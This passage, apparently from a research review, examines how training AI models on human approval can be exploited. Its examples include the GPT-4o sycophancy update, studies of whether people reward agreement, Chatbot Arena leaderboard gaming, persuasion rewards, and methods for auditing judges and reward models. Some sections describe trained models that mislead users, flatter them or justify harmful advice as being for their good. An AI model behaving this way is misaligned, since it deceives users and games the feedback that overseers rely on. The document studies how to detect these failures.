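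Williams and colleagues also let a trained policy write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, although training had included no written reasoning.

### What simulated users cannot show

The researchers' instructions determined what the simulated users liked, so the experiment is good evidence of what training does with flawed feedback, but not of how many real people give such feedback. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic and argue only that the flaws are plausible for some minority of users.

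Real users can also discover a lie later and report it, which the simulated ones could not. A traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket will complain, and a low rating at that point would count against the lie. The conversations here ended after one or two exchanges, before this could happen. Real feedback is also patchier because most people never click either button, and those who do may not be typical.

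The researchers did not train on real users because it would have been expensive and, in settings like these, possibly unethical. They cite Wen and colleagues' experiment as evidence from real people, but its judges were hired and its results on reading questions are disputed. The best-known case with real users was accidental.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

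OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the model became sycophantic because OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

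A model trained on several rewards can change abruptly when their weights change. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, while the thumbs reward scores it two points above. If the thumbs reward has a weight of w and the main one 1 − w, flattery wins when 2w is greater than 1 − w, that is, when w is above one third. Below that weight, the company would see no sign of trouble in the model's preferred answer. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published the real weights.)

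Before the release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test results than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

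The A/B test could hardly have revealed the fault because it measured much the same signals as the new reward: thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. If users like flattery, a flattering model will score well on both the test and the reward. The expert testers were useful because they judged conversations by OpenAI's written principles for the model and had no personal stake in the advice.

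Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

The episode is weaker evidence against thumbs data than people often assume. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it has not published a comparison that removed only the thumbs reward. The two accounts are also a little hard to reconcile, because the first describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of shaping the model, while the second describes a reward that the update introduced. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was the first time OpenAI had used such a reward and that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

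### Do people's choices reward agreement?

OpenAI's explanation assumes that people favour answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers fitted a formula that predicted people's choices from the labels. It was right about 71% of the time, close to the accuracy of a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but more truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

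The preference data rewarded both truthful and sycophantic answers, so optimisation had mixed effects. Sharma, Tong and colleagues used the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers. The chosen answers were less likely to agree with a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes and to praise work that the user liked. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must also have contributed.

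The same researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that endorsed them with replies that corrected them. The Claude 2 reward model rated the endorsement higher 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the endorsements were the most convincing of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually rated it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold these beliefs themselves, so their mistakes came from persuasion rather than flattery.

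Much of this research wrongly counts agreement as a fault even when the user is right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) avoids this by defining sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user's message reveals. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify each user's claim, using categories such as valid, invalid and contested, before scoring how strongly each answer agreed with it. This grader matched human verdicts on about 92% of test cases.

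They applied this to three sets of human choices. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from members of the public who vote on answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. The table shows the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
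|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that much of the preference for agreement is a preference for agreeing with people who are right, so it is too broad to say that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. The last row is more worrying for training on users' approval, because people were far more likely to favour undue agreement on moral and personal matters in the one dataset where real users judged answers to their own questions. The users' personal stake is only one possible reason, since the datasets also differ in topics, models and instructions.

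A weak preference can also have a large effect once a policy trains on it. In the Chatbot Arena pairs where one answer was more agreeable, people chose that answer about 59% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.36 in a Bradley–Terry model. If two answers differed only in agreeableness, training the best policy under a KL penalty of β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer over the other by about 37. In practice, the reward for accuracy would often counteract this, as it did in the Claude 2 experiments.

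### When people like what misleads them

The preference data doesn't measure how people are affected when they get the answer they like. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this in a randomised experiment. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

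In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight rounds. Half got a version that endorsed their actions, and the rest got one that did not. On a seven-point scale, those who got the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. A second experiment, in which 804 people read about invented conflicts, showed the same pattern, with larger effects on their judgement.

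This is strong evidence that training on these ratings would reward the version that makes people surer of themselves. It is less certain that people in the live experiment were wrong to be surer, since nobody had heard the other side of each conflict. In the invented conflicts, Reddit users had already judged that the person was at fault.

In ordinary use, too, people can give higher ratings to conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users might come to hold false beliefs, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. Severe risks were rare. Even the most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate,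 those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a thumbs-up more often than average.

The tool measured the potential for harm, and in most cases nobody knows what the person did next. In some of the exceptions, people sent messages that Claude had drafted and later told it that the words weren't really theirs. The high ratings might also be due to the subject rather than the potential for harm, because risky conversations were concentrated in areas such as relationships and health, where people may be more grateful for any reply.

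Information about the user makes undue agreement more common even without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before the user's message, and inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points. A conversation with a different invented person also raised it, while a long neutral text lowered it slightly. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a general effect. The new result is evidence of a general effect, though the users were invented and a model did the grading. It also counts against more personalisation, which OpenAI planned as one of its first responses to the episode.

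### When the public votes

Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes into a public ranking that AI companies advertise. A company can rank higher through luck, by entering many versions and publishing the best result, or by building a version that voters like more.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented the first. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models, while academic laboratories had tested none. To measure the benefit, they entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

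LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the margin of error. That is correct, but the optimizer's curse arises from this kind of error. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, or a standard error of about 10. If 27 equally good versions had margins that wide, the best score would be too high by about 20 points on average. LMArena estimates that the best score would be 11 points too high after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which fits a standard error of about 5. It adds that the advantage disappears as new votes come in, and that any company may test private versions.

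LMArena is more convincing about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues claim about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and both figures come from a simulation whose spread they chose. Any large gain has to come from a better model, according to LMArena, but that is true only if voters prefer better models, and Llama 4 is a reason to doubt that they do.

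Meta's entry on the LMArena leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users noticed that the public release of Maverick lacked the lively, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised "to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the entry's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. The public version later ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews.

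Arena's *Sentiment Control* estimated that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That advantage is worth about 100 points on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and it is several times the gap between the two identical entries. When the organisers adjusted the ranking for tone, emojis and formatting, the experimental Maverick fell and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask the chatbot to insult them.

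These figures come from observed votes, so cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways. No one checked whether the two versions of Maverick were equally accurate. The case shows that a company can win votes with a version that differs from its product, and it suggests that style accounted for much of that version's success. Proving exploitation would require an independent measure of quality, which the site does not have.

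### Rewarding persuasion

A developer could also reward a model for changing people's minds instead of for winning their approval. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, 2025). They had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models and measured how far the conversations shifted people's views. For some of the models, a reward model trained on earlier conversations scored several possible replies at each turn and chose the one it rated most persuasive.

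Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to persuade added up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made less difference. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion reduced accuracy, which the reward did not take into account. The false claims may not have been what persuaded people, because a model that makes more factual claims in each reply may be more convincing and also get more of them wrong.

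A reward based on what people do, rather than what they say they believe, would have the same problem. Suppose a developer rewarded a model for the donations it raised for a charity. A donor may have good reasons to give, so a donation is not in itself a sign of a mistake. But the developer could not tell which donors the model had informed and which it had misled.

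## Can exploitation be detected from the judgements?

A record of approvals doesn't show which approvals were mistakes. The direct way to find out is a *gold audit*, in which researchers check a sample of outputs with a slower, more reliable method than the training judges used. Audits are expensive, so a developer may also look for warning signs in the judgements themselves, such as judges contradicting one another more often than they used to. These signs are cheaper to collect, but nearly all of them can have causes other than exploitation.

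### The gold audit, step by step

Suppose a company has trained a policy to write programs, using verdicts from reviewers who had ten minutes per program. It could audit the result as follows.

1. Take programming problems that played no part in the training. Have the policy from before training and the policy from after it each write a program for every problem.
2. Remove anything that reveals which version wrote a program, and shuffle the programs together.
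3. Give them to reviewers from the same pool as before, with the same ten minutes and the same tools. Each reviewer gets a mix of both versions, but never two programs for the same problem.
4. Have testers who haven't seen the verdicts find out whether each program really works, however long that takes.
5. Keep the problems that both versions got wrong, and compare the share of wrong programs that the reviewers approved.

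Mixing the versions stops one lenient reviewer from distorting the comparison. The testers have to examine rejected programs as well as approved ones, because the false positive rate is the share of all wrong programs that reviewers approve. Testing only the approved programs would show what share of approvals were mistaken, which also falls when the policy writes more working programs. Wen and colleagues' experiment had roughly this design, and false positive rates rose by 18 to 24 points.

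The testers must also catch the errors that the reviewers miss. Suppose the reviewers approved 40 of 100 wrong programs before training and 50 of 100 afterwards. If the testers recognised all of these wrong programs except 20 of the 50 approved after training, they would count those 20 as correct and find 30 approvals among the remaining 80. The audit would then show the approval rate for wrong programs falling from 40% to 37.5%, when it had actually risen to 50%.

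### How many outputs an audit needs

If the false positive rate is p₁ before training and p₂ afterwards, the number of wrong outputs needed from each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 40% to 50%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25)/0.01, or about 385.

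Nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong, so the testers have to check many more than that.

| Rise in false positive rate | Wrong outputs per version | Outputs to check if 40% are wrong | Outputs to check if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 95 | 238 | 950 |
| 40% to 50% | 385 | 963 | 3,850 |
| 40% to 45% | 1,531 | 3,828 | 15,310 |

At half an hour per output, checking 963 outputs from each of the two versions takes 963 hours. The time needed goes up as the policy improves, because wrong outputs become harder to find.

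Matching the two versions by problem can reduce the number needed. Suppose that among the problems both versions got wrong, reviewers approve both programs 30% of the time, only the later one 20% of the time and only the earlier one 10% of the time. The false positive rates are again 40% and 50%, but about 230 problems are now enough, because difficult problems affect both versions alike. However, the result then applies only to problems that both versions get wrong.

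A company that audits its policy at ten points during training also risks false alarms. If nothing has changed, ten independent audits at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

### Warning signs that need no right answers

Cheaper checks look at how the judges behave as training proceeds.

| Check | Possible sign of exploitation | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs | A judge reverses her own verdicts more often | The outputs have become equally good |
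| Swapped order | Verdicts depend more on position | The outputs are equally good, or reading one helps her judge the next |
| Agreement between judges | Falls as outputs get confusing, or rises as they appeal to a shared bias | The outputs are equally good, or really are clearer |
| Decision time | Judges approve faster, or struggle for longer | The outputs are better, or more detailed |
| Confidence | Judges feel surer but are no more consistent | They have got used to the task |
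| Planted errors | Judges miss more of them | The new outputs are longer or cover harder material |

In a repeat test, the judge sees some pairs of outputs again once she has had time to forget them. If she picks a given output with probability p each time, she gives the same verdict twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% when p is 0.9 and 52% when p is 0.6. A fall from 82% to 52% during training means she now finds the outputs hard to tell apart, either because they are equally good or because she can't follow them. She should also rejudge some pairs from before training. If her verdicts on those have become less consistent too, the likely cause is tiredness or a change in her standards.

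Showing a judge the same pair again, either in the same order or reversed, separates the effect of position from her ordinary inconsistency. If she changes her mind on 10% of pairs repeated in the same order and on 30% of pairs shown in reverse, the order accounts for the extra 20 percentage points. Researchers sometimes copy each recorded choice with the order reversed instead, as Clifford, Amir and colleagues did in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026). This balances the positions in the data, but it can't show whether the judge would have chosen differently if she had seen the reverse order.

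Agreement between judges needs a correction for chance. Suppose judges approve 60% of outputs early in training and 90% later. Two judges who approved at random at those rates would agree 52% of the time at first and 82% later. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, measures how far the actual agreement exceeds that level:

κ = (actual − chance)/(1 − chance).

If actual agreement rises from 70% to 85%, kappa falls from 0.38 to 0.17. The judges seem to agree more, but their agreement contains less information about individual outputs. Kappa can also fall because almost every output is excellent, which leaves the judges few differences to agree on.

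Decision time is probably the weakest of these signs. Pallez and colleagues suggest that a person breeding pictures may be bored when she spends less time on each generation or glances between candidates less often, but she may instead be close to finding a very good one. Time can also stay about the same while judgement gets worse, as it did for Wen and colleagues' judges. It is uninformative if judges always use all the time they are allowed.

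It is easy to ask judges how confident they are, and their answers are most useful alongside the repeat test. If a judge has become more confident in her verdicts but reverses them as often as before, she has not become more reliable. She may only have learned to use the top half of the confidence scale, which would show in her answers on old pairs.

### Planting errors

Planted errors are the most informative of the cheap checks because the researchers know where the errors are. They insert the same kinds of error into outputs from both versions of the policy and count how many the judges miss. The judges should mark where the error is, so that rejecting an output for an unrelated reason doesn't count as finding it. Since every altered output is known to be wrong, the researchers don't have to search for naturally occurring errors. They need about 385 altered outputs from each version to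 detect a rise in the miss rate from 40% to 50%.

The same method can distinguish equally good outputs from confusing ones. Suppose judges split evenly between two programs. The researchers break one in a way its buyers would certainly care about and show the pair to new judges. If the programs were equally good and easy to follow, nearly everyone should now prefer the intact one. If the judges still split evenly, they cannot assess these programs.

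Planted errors usually make judges look better than they are. The errors left in a trained policy's outputs are ones that judges missed during training, whereas planted errors have not been filtered this way. A researcher also plants only the kinds of error she can think of. If neither she nor the reviewers think of very large numbers, for example, she will not plant a bug in how a program handles them, and the reviewers' failure to check for such bugs will not lower their scores.

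### Contradictions as cycles

Repeat tests use up judging time, but the choices a judge has already made may contain contradictions. Llorà, Sastry and colleagues (2005) worked on interactive genetic algorithms, a branch of interactive evolution. In *Combating user fatigue in iGAs*, they used the order implied by a person's choices to model her preferences. The University of Illinois patent *Methods and systems for interactive computing* describes the procedure. Each candidate becomes a point in a graph, and each choice an arrow from the winner to the loser. If a path of arrows leads from a candidate back to itself, the person has contradicted herself.

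Suppose a user compares five candidates and chooses, in this order, A over B, C over D, B over C and D over E. If each choice is drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser, the arrows form a chain from A to E. For each candidate, the program follows the arrows forwards to count the candidates beaten by that one, directly or indirectly, and backwards to count those that beat it, directly or indirectly. The candidate's score here is the first count minus the second.

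The user then chooses D over B, which creates a cycle among three of the five candidates, from B to C to D and back to B. The program breaks the cycle by deleting the oldest choice in it, C over D, and counts again.

| Candidate | Beats, before | Loses to, before | Score, before | Beats, after | Loses to, after | Score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | +4 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | +2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
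| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| D | 1 | 3 | −2 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| E | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A single choice has moved D from fourth place to first. The program trains a model on such rankings and uses it to propose new candidates, so the search will now favour candidates like D. This is reasonable if the user has changed her mind, as the program assumes when it deletes the oldest choice. If her last click was a mistake, the program has kept it and deleted a sound judgement. The patent mentions alternatives, such as asking the user which choice she meant.

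The patent also defines a measure of consistency that depends on how many candidates belong to at least one cycle. If that number rises during a search, the candidates may have become confusing or very similar, or the user may have changed her criteria. A cycle made of choices from the same minute is unlikely to come from a slow change of taste, so the dates of the choices help distinguish these causes. Some people also contradict themselves when they weigh several qualities against one another, as Tversky's students did.

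An absence of cycles is weak evidence of consistency unless the user has had a fair chance to contradict herself. A knockout tournament can never produce a cycle, because each loser drops out. Even a user who clicks at random on all ten pairs of five candidates will avoid contradiction about 12% of the time. This affects the patent's main result, which comes from an experiment in which people compared samples of synthetic speech. Only two of 15 runs with the new method ended in an inconsistent state, and the inventors report a large gain in consistency over the older method. But the new method also requires far fewer choices, which leaves fewer opportunities for contradiction.

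The treatment of ties could help a confusing candidate. The user gives the same answer for "equal", "don't know" and "don't care", and the program then gives each of the two candidates the other's wins and losses. If she cannot make sense of a candidate and gives this answer when comparing it with the current favourite, the candidate gets all of the favourite's wins and losses.

### What do the judges reward?

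Another way to look for exploitable errors is to find which features of an output win approval. *Constitutional AI* trains a language model to follow a written list of principles. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) work backwards from people's choices to a list of principles that might explain those choices.

A language model receives a pair of answers, along with the one a person chose, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair. The program drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs and keeps those that agree most often with people's choices. To test the final list, a model uses it to predict choices on pairs that were not used to make it.

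Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels in a set of human choices, so that the worse answer counted as preferred. Using a list that the method produced from 65 pairs, GPT-4o predicted the reversed choices 66% of the time, compared with 27% when it had no list and picked the better answer. With the full set of 648 pairs, half of them for testing, the figures were 61% and 34%. The method can therefore recover preferences that the model doesn't share. On the original labels, GPT-4o predicted about equally well with or without the list, so accuracy is a poor test of the list in that case. The same problem would arise with a bias that people and the model share, such as a preference for confident answers.

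The same list can also give different judgements depending on how it is applied. Clifford and colleagues compared having a language model read the whole list and decide with taking a majority vote across the principles. The two methods agreed on 73% of pairs, and on 78% after vague principles were rewritten. When two different models applied the same principle to a pair and both judged it relevant, they agreed 73% of the time, against a baseline of 81% within a single model. Different lists can also predict the choices equally well, so a principle on a list is a hypothesis to test.

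In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find the features first and name them afterwards. They represent the meaning of each answer in a pair as a list of numbers and subtract one list from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from an average of four out of 32 features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes that feature in words. The researchers discard descriptions that don't fit other pairs, and estimate how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length stays the same.

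Across seven datasets, predictions from these features beat guessing by about two thirds as much as a trained reward model did. Where people had written down their reasons, 60% of the explanations matched one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The method found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI.

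Some of the preferences look exploitable. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. The annotators may rightly have wanted an answer where one was possible, but Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn to avoid all uncertainty. In Community Alignment, stressing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The examples suggest that people disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to their questions, but a reward model might also penalise it where it is relevant.

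The strongest effect in the Chatbot Arena votes was a 31-point penalty for refusals. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer properly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. The researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 strongest examples and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing scores 25%), with no clear loss on other tests. Because the researchers changed the votes and the reward model changed with them, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. Reversing such votes also moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points in a recalculated ranking, and Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

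The voters may not have made a mistake. Someone who asks for a violent story and votes for the answer that provides one knows what she wants, and her vote is an error only by the standard of developers who want the model to refuse.

Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numerical representation they use is unlikely to capture correctness. Their method can therefore show that people reward a confident tone, but only an audit can show whether the tone hides errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges approve 60% of confident wrong answers and 35% of cautious wrong answers, both before and after training. If training raises the share of wrong answers with a confident tone from 30% to 70%, the false positive rate rises from 42.5% to 52.5%. The change in tone accounts for the whole rise, because the judges are no easier to fool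 with either kind of answer than before. If an audit found a rate of 60%, the policy would be gaining from something else as well.

### The bias that every judge shares

Let a judge's score for an output be q + b + e, where q is the output's true quality, b is a bias that all the judges share, and e is a random error that is different each time. If two judges score the same output, or one judge scores it twice, the scores differ by e₁ − e₂. Both q and b cancel, so comparing these scores cannot detect the shared bias, however large it is.

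A shared bias can even make judges look more reliable. If quality and random error vary equally and there is no bias, two judges' scores correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0.71 with true quality. If the judges also share a bias that is unrelated to quality but varies just as much, their correlation with each other rises to 0.67, while their correlation with quality falls to 0.58.

If a program fails only on large numbers, reviewers who never test large numbers will approve it each time they review it, whatever order the programs are shown in. They will agree with one another and be confident, and their choices need not contain cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

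Statistical methods that estimate how reliable each judge is have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues alternate between inferring the most probable "true" preference for each pair, giving more weight to reliable judges, and estimating each judge's reliability from how well her votes fit those preferences. Suppose four judges always choose by tone, a fifth chooses by factual accuracy, and the two criteria favour different answers in 30% of pairs. The method will treat the four judges' choice as the true preference, rate them as almost perfectly reliable and give the fifth a reliability of about 70%. Her votes then count for less, so training pushes the policy harder towards the wrong answers in those pairs than it would if all five votes counted equally.

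## Can exploitation be detected inside the models?

When every judge shares a bias, researchers cannot detect it in the judgements, but they may be able to detect it in the models trained on them. They can have a reward model score thousands of slightly altered answers, a task that would tire human judges, and they can inspect the intermediate values it computes to produce each score.

Comparing a reward model with human judges can reveal only its errors about what they prefer, such as overrating jargon that they dislike. If the judges themselves overrate confident answers and the reward model has learned to do the same, the comparison won't reveal the error because their ratings agree.

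| Method | Errors about the judge | Errors by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers, compared with people's choices | Finds them | Misses them |
| Altered answers, compared with known right answers | Finds those that affect correctness | Finds those the reward model has copied |
| Disagreement between reward models | Finds those the models don't share | Misses those they all learn |
| Outliers in a reward model's representation | Finds those that produce unusual answers | Misses those that ordinary answers exploit |
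| Probes on the policy | Finds them if they affect its activations | The same |

### Changing one feature at a time

As with the Chatbot Arena votes, a correlation between length and score can't separate the effect of length from that of content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) instead built *counterfactual pairs*, two answers that differ mainly in one feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both answers were rewrites, so any quirks of GPT-4o's rewriting should appear in both.

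Researchers tested how four open reward models responded to length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each feature. Three people also judged each pair of answers, and their majority verdict was the standard. The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60% of pairs, compared with 34% for people. They preferred the answer with more jargon in 48% of pairs, compared with 21% for people. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39% of the time.

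The reward models' choices differed from people's on more than 50% of the jargon pairs. If the two had been unrelated, they would have differed on about 49% (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209), so the scores did not predict which version people preferred. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the human verdicts, since the judges were far from unanimous.

The jargon error probably comes from a slight imbalance in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose that answer 54% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon may come with real expertise, and a reward model can't easily tell whether people liked the jargon or the expertise.

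The test cannot detect a bias that a reward model has accurately learned from people, such as a bias towards lists or flattery. The reward models picked the list in about 90% of pairs, but people picked it about as often, so the reward models appeared almost faultless. They also chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra comparisons in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. Disagreement on jargon fell by 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 31. Disagreement on length fell by 3 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 18 to a rise of 11. A test with 100 pairs is too small to confirm a modest reduction in bias, though it can reveal a large bias.

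### Testing against known answers

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models mostly on questions with known answers, so it didn't need human verdicts as the standard. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a right answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the one without the hedge.

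To test for length bias, researchers gave each reward model a wrong answer to a school maths problem and either a short or a long version of a right answer. An older model scored the long version higher. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, were biased towards short answers instead and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

One test for sycophancy used only questions that the reward model got right by itself, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. With the suggestion added, reward models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. Using only those questions excluded cases where deferring to the user might have been reasonable.

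These tests can detect errors by the judge, because a reward model that has copied people's preference for confidence will fail them. They can't show whether the fault came from the people or the training. Giving the same pairs to human judges would help tell which.

Fein and colleagues also looked at how the biases are stored. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and computes the score from them. The researchers averaged the activations for hedged answers and for direct ones, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. For an answer with activations h, they then replaced h with

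h − (p · h) × p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. This greatly reduced the bias against hedging, and the same method worked on length and, in three of the five models, on the position of an answer in a list. Average accuracy on a general test hardly changed.

The method failed on sycophancy. Nothing they tried reduced agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other harm. They suggest that agreement is mixed up with signals the reward model needs. They also could not find a simple correction for a weaker bias, in which reward models favour or penalise the writing style of particular language models.

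Finding a bias doesn't show how much damage it does under optimisation. When Fein and colleagues removed the length direction and picked the best of 64 answers to maths problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Disagreement between reward models

Bias tests can only find biases that somebody has thought of, but an *ensemble* can also reveal errors that nobody anticipated. An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random settings. If one model overrates an answer by accident, the others probably won't, so disagreement between them is a sign that the answer may be overrated.

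Developers can also turn the warning into a penalty during training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The invented scores below show how the three methods differ, with half the variance subtracted in the third.

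| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | With penalty | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fools one model | 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.7 | 1 |
| Fools all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Under averaging, one model's error can determine the winner. The other two rules prevent this, but no rule helps if all five models make the same error.

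Coste and colleagues used Gao's design, with a large reward model in place of people, and in some runs flipped 25% of the labels. They combined the scores of several reward models by taking the lowest score, penalising variance between the scores, or taking a plain average. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, there was no over-optimisation under the first two methods, with or without flipped labels. The plain average led to over-optimisation when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which reduced quality considerably.

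This test favoured ensembles because the judge was right by definition and the flipped labels followed no pattern that all five models could learn. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human preferences for two of its three tasks and reported less encouraging results.

Researchers trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five base models that differed only in the random seed of their original training on text. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when two reward models from different base models each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time in both tasks that used human preferences. Their rankings also diverged further as a policy was trained on one of them, so growing disagreement could serve as a warning of exploitation.

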